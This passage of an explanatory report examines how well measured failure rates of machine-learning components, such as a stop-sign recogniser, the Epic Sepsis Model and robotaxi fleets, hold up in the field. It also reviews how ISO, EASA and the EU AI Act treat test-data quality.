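Bloomfield and Rushby point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood a "fair chance" of success differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously concerned about the seals in cold weather.

They deal with doubtful inputs by varying them and seeing what changes. In one of their models, a software test may have a wrong answer key, much like a test set with faulty labels, and an incorrect system passes 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if developers first check that the specification is suitable for testing. They say the inputs were "plucked from the air", but the results still suggest that checking the answer key could be more useful than running more tests.

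CBI reduces the problem by asking the assessor for only one or two beliefs, but those can still decide the result. For example, a 0.35% suspicion that tests were correlated raised Salako and Zhao's upper limit more than 2,000-fold. Such a calculation shows a decision-maker which belief the claim depends on and whether anyone can defend it. A tree of opinions can show where most of the uncertainty enters, and therefore which evidence to ask for next. The record of defeaters in Assurance 2.0 shows which known objections the decision-maker is being asked to accept.

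For the stop-sign claim, an assessor can avoid naming an exact level of doubt by calculating how much the target can tolerate. Suppose the test supports a limit of 0.001 if its data are sound. The developer also checks a separate random sample of real encounters, which contains no misses and so puts a ceiling on the miss rate even if the test set is worthless. The formula with a ceiling then gives these results, with each ceiling calculated at 99.99% confidence:

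| Random encounters without a miss | Ceiling on the miss rate | Doubt about the test set that the target tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.088 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0092 | 12% |
| 4,601 | 0.0020 | Any amount |

This is more cautious than the Bayesian calculation with 50 encounters, because the clean sample lowers the ceiling but leaves the doubt unchanged. The assessor only has to judge whether the doubt is clearly below the figure in the last column. For a collection of street images, a doubt below 12% is much easier to defend than one below 0.1%, which few people could defend. With 4,601 clean encounters, the random sample supports the target without the doubtful test set.

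## Do measured failure rates hold in use, and how can field data correct them?

Researchers have sometimes checked a measured failure rate by collecting new test data or by following a model in service. The new rate was often higher than the original, and they could explain only part of the difference.

### A test set built twice

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, two standard image collections. They took images from the same sources as the original teams and repeated the labelling procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

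The change looks different when expressed as an error rate:

| Model | Error on the original set | Error on the new set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| Random features on CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| Best on ImageNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |

Better models generally lost fewer accuracy points, which Recht and colleagues take as a sign of greater robustness. But in these examples the better models' error rates grew by a larger factor, and a failure-rate claim depends on the error rate. A 2.8-fold increase would raise the stop-sign recogniser's pfd from 0.0018 to 0.0050.

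Chance cannot explain such drops, because with 10,000 images it shifts accuracy by at most two points at 99.99% confidence. If developers had tuned their models to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they did not. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

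Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the first team had matched difficulty. That team had shown each image to about ten annotators and judged how easy it was by the share who accepted its label. Some doubtful images score high by luck, and the candidate pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did. With 40 new annotators per image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

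A developer who picks archive images to match the difficulty of road images could make the same mistake. In one version of Engstrom and colleagues' simple model, a set matched with ten annotators per image is still 29% like its source pool, and this falls to 9% with 40 annotators.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually judge it by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing at random would give an area of 0.5.

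Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, Fierce Healthcare reported, while the developer's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. According to the NHLBI, an American government health institute, the researchers defined sepsis differently from the developer, whose definition relied on the treatment patients received. The two results therefore partly measure different things. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the hospitalizations with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

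For the second version, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the developer had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so the general level held up. But the sites differed in ways that a single figure would hide:

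| Health system | Area under the curve | Score at which the model caught 60% of the cases studied | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood test | Share of all cases caught if excluded ones count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20.0% | 48% |

The hospital in Michigan would catch well under 60% of these cases if it copied Emory's alert threshold. The developer advised these exclusions because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. A patient with sepsis still needs help in that hour, so a miss rate for the whole service should include the excluded cases.

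Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems to work better on sepsis that begins before admission, and worse in specialist hospitals with more complex patients. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they run blood tests. The study does not establish how much each contributes.

Measured performance depends on the unit of counting here too, as it did for frames and drives. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for the second version of the model when each hospitalization counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately.

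### Separate estimates for driving situations

Few studies seem to directly compare a driving component's miss rate in testing with its miss rate in the field. Much of the research compares simulation with reality instead. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 107 studies that compare sensor data or perception. Common measures include how similar the images look, which is not enough to support a failure-rate claim. Another 23 studies in the survey report no measure.

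CUBICS could use field data to make such a comparison. This method, from Herd and colleagues, keeps a separate record for each driving situation and weights the records by how often the situations occur. A vehicle can run a new detector in shadow mode, where the detector processes real camera images but does not control the car. If the vehicle estimates an 80% chance that the weather is dry and a 20% chance that it is rainy, a missed detection adds 0.8 of a failure to the dry record and 0.2 to the rainy one. Estimates of how often each situation occurs also improve with use.

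Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 periods of operation in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates, and remained more uncertain for rare situations. They then tested a detector called YOLOv12 on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
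| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall figure does not show the problem in fog. If the 22 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate in fog would be 8% to 45%, so the weakness is probably real. However, several of these people may appear in the same image, which would weaken the evidence.

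Splitting the data and recombining them gave the same overall estimate, 0.653, because the frequencies came from the same images. A fleet with a different mix of conditions would have a different estimate, such as 0.616 if half the people it encounters appear on clear days and half on rainy nights. All of this evidence comes from a benchmark, so nobody has yet shown that the recombined estimate matches a fleet's real miss rate.

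The method also depends on identifying the situation correctly. If 1% of the clear-day records were mislabelled "foggy dawn or dusk", the estimate for fog would rise from 0.25 to about 0.50. The uncertainty calculated with Herd and colleagues' formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because the mislabelled records count as extra evidence, although they state that such mistakes increase uncertainty.

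CUBICS does not reduce the weight of old results over time, so a long good record can hide a recent deterioration, such as one caused by a camera fault. To notice such changes, a developer needs a separate estimate for recent use.

### Failures that leave no trace

Field data also have label errors, most obviously when nobody notices a failure. If a car misses a stop sign on an empty road and drives on, its log may show a road without a sign. The 2026 sepsis study counted patients as sepsis cases only after they had received antibiotics and a test for infection. Patients with unrecognised sepsis therefore counted as healthy, although an alarm should help them most.

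The alarm can also influence the labels. A warning may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a sepsis case, which makes the warning look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the number of sepsis cases after the hospitals switched models, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

An intervention can hide a failure of the function or make a correct warning look false. Suppose the stop-sign recogniser misses 20 of 10,000 signs, but a safety driver brakes in 15 of those cases before the miss becomes apparent. If the log records those 15 cases as normal stops, the measured miss rate is 0.0005 instead of 0.002.

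In medicine, successful treatment often causes the opposite error. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, studied models whose warnings lead doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without a warning, the model flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those. The model then appears to have missed a third of the cases, because 60 patients deteriorate and it flagged 40 of them, but it missed only 20 of the original 100, or a fifth.

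Ansari and colleagues correct this by estimating how many bad outcomes the warnings prevented. In the example, adding the 40 prevented cases to the 60 observed ones gives 20 misses in 100. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate of the share of cases caught was off by about 40% of the true value when warnings raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

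The correction needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and an unrecorded factor could distort that estimate without being detectable in the data. It also assumes that the model affects treatment only through its warnings. Correcting for a safety driver's interventions is easier because the developer can run the stop-sign recogniser on the images recorded before the driver braked.

### Comparing robotaxis with people on the same streets

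A fleet can also look safe because it drives in easy places. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles, so a robotaxi fleet with 1.5 looks slightly safer. But if the fleet drives only 10% of its miles downtown, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 1.3, so the fleet crashes more often than they would.

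Exposure matching corrects this by weighting human crash rates by the robotaxis' mileage in each place, much as importance weighting does for test images. Driving hours matter for the same reason. If the fleet avoids late evenings, the human figure should exclude them too. Because place and time may interact, the ideal comparison would use human crash rates for each combination of the two.

The American robotaxi company Waymo (2023) lists road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and operating hours among the conditions a fair comparison with human drivers must account for. It now publishes its mileage with a "dynamic benchmark", which adjusts the human crash rate to where its cars drive. Matching the benchmark to the period of driving is harder. One file listed in Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) covers September 2020 to June 2025 but appears to use a human benchmark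 from 2022.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas. The company reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a 95% reduction, than its benchmark predicts for average human drivers over the same distance in those areas. These figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for the benchmark. A count this small is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, 8.8 crashes, would be 85% below the benchmark if the benchmark is accurate.

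Comparisons with other data support this result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes one covering 7.1 million miles that found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, after correcting for vehicle type, road type and unreported human crashes. Another used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Police reports and insurance claims have different gaps, so their agreement makes it less likely that missing records explain the whole result.

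These figures describe whole vehicles, so they do not show how often a stop-sign recogniser fails. They also apply only to the kinds of streets and weather in which the cars have driven.

### Releasing a fleet in stages

A new vehicle has no field record, so companies often start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) calculated how confident one can be, under this approach, that the fleet will get through its next period without a mishap. That claim is much easier to support than a claim of a very low failure rate.

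The assessor needs one starting belief, the probability P that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. Suppose the fleet completes a number of independent trips without one. The chance that it will also complete k times as many further trips is at least the smallest value of this expression, for any x between 0 and 1:

(P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the trips so far. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the result is lowest when x is about 0.7, where it equals 0.94. A pilot fleet of constant size that has driven for two months without a mishap therefore has at least a 94% chance of driving the next ten months without one.

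A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If new vehicles arrive at a constant rate, a year without mishaps supports about another year and a half, because k = 5 becomes √6 − 1 = 1.45 in calendar time. Five years without mishaps would support another 7.2 years, but only 5.8 if the factory then doubles production. The developer should therefore calculate the next period from the planned number of trips.

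A weaker starting belief (a lower P) helps much less. For 95% confidence with a constant fleet, a P of 0.92 supports a future period five times as long as the past one, while a P of 0.5 supports one only a fifth as long. Careful development does not guarantee a high P. Bishop and colleagues give the example of the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

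A learned recogniser almost certainly has faults, so the "no faults" argument fits better where a simple, separately verified monitor can stop the vehicle, as with a heavy truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace "no faults" with a failure probability low enough to hardly matter over the next period, which may work in the early stages. Mishaps also have to mean accidents or near misses rather than missed signs, because a recogniser that meets its target with a pfd of 0.001 would probably still miss a sign within the first few thousand encounters.

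A single mishap destroys all the confidence gained in this way. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it meets its target, and the developer then needs a method that allows for them.

### Keeping evidence after an update

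The staged calculation also assumes that the vehicle does not change, but a total collected over several years may combine results from many software versions. Of Waymo's 271 million miles, more than 90 million date from the first half of 2026. IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this requirement too strict because small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability.

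They extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) with a belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Their driving example moves a vehicle from one city to another, but the same calculation applies to a software update. The company wants 95% confidence that the fatality rate is below one per 100 million miles. It starts with 90% confidence that the rate is 100 times lower than this, both before and after the change, and with 95% confidence that the change does no harm. Their formula gives these requirements:

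| Fatality-free miles before the change | Fatality-free miles needed after it |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 75.5 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Earlier driving can replace most of the new driving, but too much of it makes the amount of new driving required rise again. This happens because the company has not ruled out that the new version narrowly fails to meet the limit when the old one is nearly perfect. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, which makes this combination look more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable, but the company's stated beliefs allow it. To exclude it, the company would have to show that the change is safe however good the old version was.

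The result depends heavily on confidence in the change. At 97%, the 460 million earlier miles would be enough without any new ones. At 80%, which is lower than the 90% confidence in the engineering goal, they would not reduce the requirement at all.

Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar changes have made earlier systems worse. The case for confidence is strong if the developer adds an independent safety monitor and changes nothing else, because the new system should then fail only where the old one did. It is weaker for a retrained recogniser, which may miss signs that the old version detected.

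For a recogniser, the developer can measure this loss directly by running both versions on the same random recordings from the road. The new version's pfd cannot exceed the old version's pfd plus the share of signs that only the old version finds. Reviewers need to check only the images on which the two versions disagree, instead of labelling everything again. If the new version loses 20 signs in 100,000 independent encounters, the upper limit on the loss is about 0.0004 at 99.99% confidence, so a limit of 0.0015 for the old version becomes 0.0019 for the new one. Three more updates with the same loss would raise the limit to 0.0031, unless the developer also gives credit for signs that only the new versions find or tests the latest version again.

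## What do standards and regulators ask of test data?

The main standards and laws name most of the test-data qualities that a failure-rate claim depends on, but none of them sets a limit on how far a test set may fall short. The developer therefore has to propose the limits, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept them. A developer who re-weights the test results, audits the labels and makes a deduction for every remaining gap does more than any of these documents requires.

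### Standards for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 publicly available specification (PAS) on the safety of AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS with less agreement than a full international standard needs. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues list the properties that data should have under the specification, including accuracy, completeness, correctness, representativeness and independence between data sets. Data are representative if their distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured".

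That is nearly the condition that the test profile should match the operational profile, but with no permitted distance between them. The specification also lets other standards or experts decide how finely to divide the operating conditions, and this choice can hide a mismatch, as in the earlier example of lit and unlit streets.

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a recogniser fails to detect a sign against low sun. Engineers must look for hazardous scenarios and argue that those they have not found are rare enough. The standard therefore requires coverage, expressed more in scenarios than in data sets. The developer chooses and must justify the validation target, such as a number of hours without a certain event.

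UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. It lists many points for developers to consider, including whether the training and validation data are acceptable, but sets no pass mark.

### General standards for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies functional safety, the field of IEC 61508, to AI. As a technical report, it gives advice but sets no requirements. A follow-up specification, TS 22440, is meant to add them. The report sorts AI components into three classes by how well existing safety standards fit them. A learned recogniser would probably belong in the middle class, where those standards do not fully apply but the developer can choose additional methods to compensate.

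The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any field. Part 2 provides a quality model and measures (Genorma, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*). Part 3 covers managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" (Genorma, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*). Part 4 describes a process for training and evaluation data, and its scope includes the labelling of training data (Genorma, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*). A failure-rate claim depends on the labels in the test data, so a developer would have to apply the same care to those labels.

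An organisation can follow the whole series and still choose its own thresholds. That is reasonable for standards that must cover film recommenders as well as cars, but it means that compliance alone is little evidence for a pfd of 0.002.

### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detail in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). EASA says applicants should check that their data are complete, representative, correct, traceable and suitably independent. For each property, the paper describes ways to comply that EASA expects to accept.

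To check completeness, an applicant might divide the range of conditions into boxes and count the data points in each. Another method is principal component analysis, which compresses each item to two or three numbers so that people can see the whole data set on a plot. The points should fill the plot evenly. Where they bunch together, the applicant should thin them out or add examples elsewhere.

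This advice can conflict with representativeness, because a test set with equal shares of day and night gives the wrong miss rate for real traffic. The developer would have to use separate data sets for the two purposes or weight the results afterwards.

For representativeness, EASA wants data sampled independently and "according to the right distribution". It suggests standard statistical tests for simple features such as brightness or time of day, but warns that these may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every background. The tests are designed to detect a difference, so a small sample may pass only because it is small, as the 20-sign log showed. One useful safeguard in the paper is that applicants should set their requirements before they choose a technique, so that they do not justify a convenient result afterwards.

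The test set should share no data points with the training or validation data. Ideally, it should consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. If a poor test result leads the developer to change the data or the training, a new test set may be necessary. These rules are sound, but banning shared data points is weak protection for video, because two frames a tenth of a second apart count as different data points even though they can be nearly identical.

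The guidance does call for a number in one place. Applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. One classical bound uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. With n training examples and a permitted risk of error δ, the gap is at most:

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

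A simple linear classifier with nine input features has a VC dimension of 10. To limit its gap to 0.001, half the stop-sign target, at 99.99% confidence, the developer would need about 183 million training images. Neural networks are far more flexible, and EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large to be useful for them. It suggests calculating a bound from a large separate test set instead, which requires the same assumptions about the data as the statistical test.

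The applicant defines the acceptable levels for metrics such as robustness. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that the agency does not specify which tools and processes to use either.

EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. On 3 June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

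### The MLEAP study

When EASA wrote the second issue, it expected a research project called MLEAP to supply criteria for choosing among the methods. According to EASA, the project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

For *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and tried the most promising on three aviation tasks. The first is transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target word error rate of 10%. The second is finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is helping drones avoid collisions, using the ACAS Xu system.

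| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | Flags labels that disagree with a model | Three suspect labels in the aircraft photographs, all of them correct |
| Principal component analysis | Plots the data in two dimensions | Showed sparse regions but not their cause |
| Search for rare combinations | Counts combinations of recorded attributes | Found few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents in the speech data |
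| Entropy | Measures how varied each image is | Useful as a rough check |
| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of the network respond | Hinted at good representativeness |
| Feature-space measures | Compare classes inside the model | Inconclusive |
| Risk-based checklist | Compares the data with the target population | Needed reference data and a formula from elsewhere |

Some of the favourable results are weaker than they look. The neuron-coverage experiment used the lightning-damage test set, which contained three images. Even if the model had handled all three correctly, the partners could have concluded only that its failure rate was below 63%, at 95% confidence. They then added 20 altered copies of each image and thought the much fuller plot suggested that completeness had improved, but altered copies of the same few strikes cannot show what other strikes look like.

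The entropy result also seems doubtful. The partners measured about 7 to 8 bits per image, compared this with theoretical maxima of 19.6 and 23.9, and concluded that the photographs had low complexity. Those maxima assume that every pixel could have a different value. The measured peaks near 8 suggest that the calculation used 256 brightness levels, which would limit entropy to 8 bits and mean the images were close to the maximum.

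The search for rare combinations is probably the most useful of these methods for a stop-sign developer, because it produces a list of conditions to test. It works only for recorded attributes. The search was unnecessary for ACAS Xu because its data cover every possible input value, which street-scene data will never do.

The MLEAP Consortium found that data quality management is "at a low degree of maturity", that no single method is enough, and that the results still require extensive expert analysis. Comparing two data sets is easier than judging whether one of them matches the real world, which "remains an open challenge". Although the project was meant to supply criteria, it recommended that developers, as a first step, document whether their data are complete and representative, how they checked, and why they chose that method, so that experts could judge the explanation.

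### Should training data be representative too?

The same difficulty led to a dispute in an earlier group, whose members came from companies including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative without knowing the distribution of inputs in use. They think that for images from an open environment, developers can detect some unrepresentative samples but cannot guarantee a representative one. Mammograms are easier because they all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions, and doctors know most of what makes them vary.

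Because representativeness is so hard to show, one idea was to require it only of the test set used to demonstrate compliance. Delseny and colleagues describe this as "very controversial" within the group and give two objections: developers might discover weaknesses in their training data late, which would raise costs, and the process would lose one level of verification.

The proposal is right for the failure-rate calculation. The pfd is a property of the finished recogniser, and a fair test measures it regardless of the training data. Developers often have good reason to train on an unrepresentative set, such as one with extra snow scenes so that the recogniser learns to handle snow.

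The first objection concerns the developer's budget more than the public's safety. The second is stronger, because an assessor can never be sure that the test set is representative. Suppose the test set lacks unlit streets. If the developer checked the training data separately and added unlit streets to it, the recogniser may still handle them well. But when both sets come from the same archive, both checks are likely to miss the same gap, so requiring a check of the training data as well adds little.

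### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties and reflect the setting where the system will be used. Providers must identify gaps in the data and determine how to address them.

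The European Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. No large data set could have met that requirement, so the qualifications added later were necessary, but they removed the only definite limit. A provider could perhaps argue that overlooking 0.1% of signs is the best possible result, though such errors would account for half the failure rate allowed by the stop-sign target.

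The article also allows data sets to have the required qualities either individually or in combination, which causes a problem for failure-rate claims. Suppose a developer has 900,000 training images, 21.7% of them taken at night, and 100,000 test images, 5% of them taken at night. Together they match the 20% night share in real traffic. A literal reading of the article might accept this, but the test set alone would give a miss rate of 0.0012 for a recogniser with a pfd of 0.0018.

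A European standard, prEN 18284, is meant to make the article workable. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it will cover test data and define metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the working group's convenor, shows a June 2025 outline that includes the "semantic independence of testing data". This could go further than a ban on shared data points, for example by excluding two views of the same crossroads. In August 2026, DIN's German project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a project.

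The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by late July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The new date for safety components under EU product law is 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay is meant to allow time for the technical standards to be ready.

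Neither date applies directly to the maker of a stop-sign recogniser. The Act lists cars, trains and aircraft separately, and Article 10 affects them only through AI rules that the EU writes under the laws for those products. Those rules must take the Act's requirements into account. Aviation is furthest along, since EASA proposed specifications in 2025 in response to that part of the Act.

### Checking the stop-sign claim

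An assessor of the recogniser would therefore work with documents of very different weight:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it asks of test data | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification | Representative, complete, correct, independent of training data | Developer |
| ISO 21448 | International standard | Evidence on known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Developer, with reasons |
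| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advisory report | No requirements | Not applicable |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | International standards | A managed process with quality measures | Organisation using it |
| UL 4600 | American standard | An argument that the data are acceptable | Developer |
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance; third issue proposed | Representative, complete, correctly labelled, independent of training data | Applicant |
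| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, applies from 2027 and 2028 | Sufficiently representative, as complete and free of errors as possible | Nobody so far |

Suppose the developer submits the mostly-day test, with 120 misses in 100,000 images, and claims a pfd below 0.002 for traffic in which 20% of signs appear at night. The assessor can object that a test with 5% night images is not representative of that traffic. But none of the documents specifies whether 15% would have been close enough, or requires the developer to weight the results by the day and night shares in traffic. With that weighting, the same test supports only a claim that the pfd is below 0.0032.

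The assessor can also ask for the annotation rules and have a random sample of the raw recordings relabelled. If the relabelling shows that annotators overlooked 0.1% of the signs, the assessor can demand corrections on the basis of the documents. However, the documents do not require the developer to add the remaining label errors to the measured miss rate.

An assessor can easily check whether the test set contains training images, and can see from the list of drives how many images come from each. If the 100,000 images come from only 1,000 drives, the assessor can cite the aviation guidance, which calls for independent sampling, but would have to apply the design effect to work out how many independent images the test set is equivalent to. Conditions missing from the developer's list are harder to check for. An assessor can suggest some, such as glare, but cannot confirm that the list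 is complete.

Even the confidence level is unspecified. A recogniser with 160 misses in 100,000 independent images meets the target at 95% confidence, which allows up to 176 misses, but fails at 99.99%, which allows up to 149. Either result could go into a compliant safety case. An assessor can at least require the developer to record the confidence level, the permitted mismatch and the permitted rate of label faults before testing begins.
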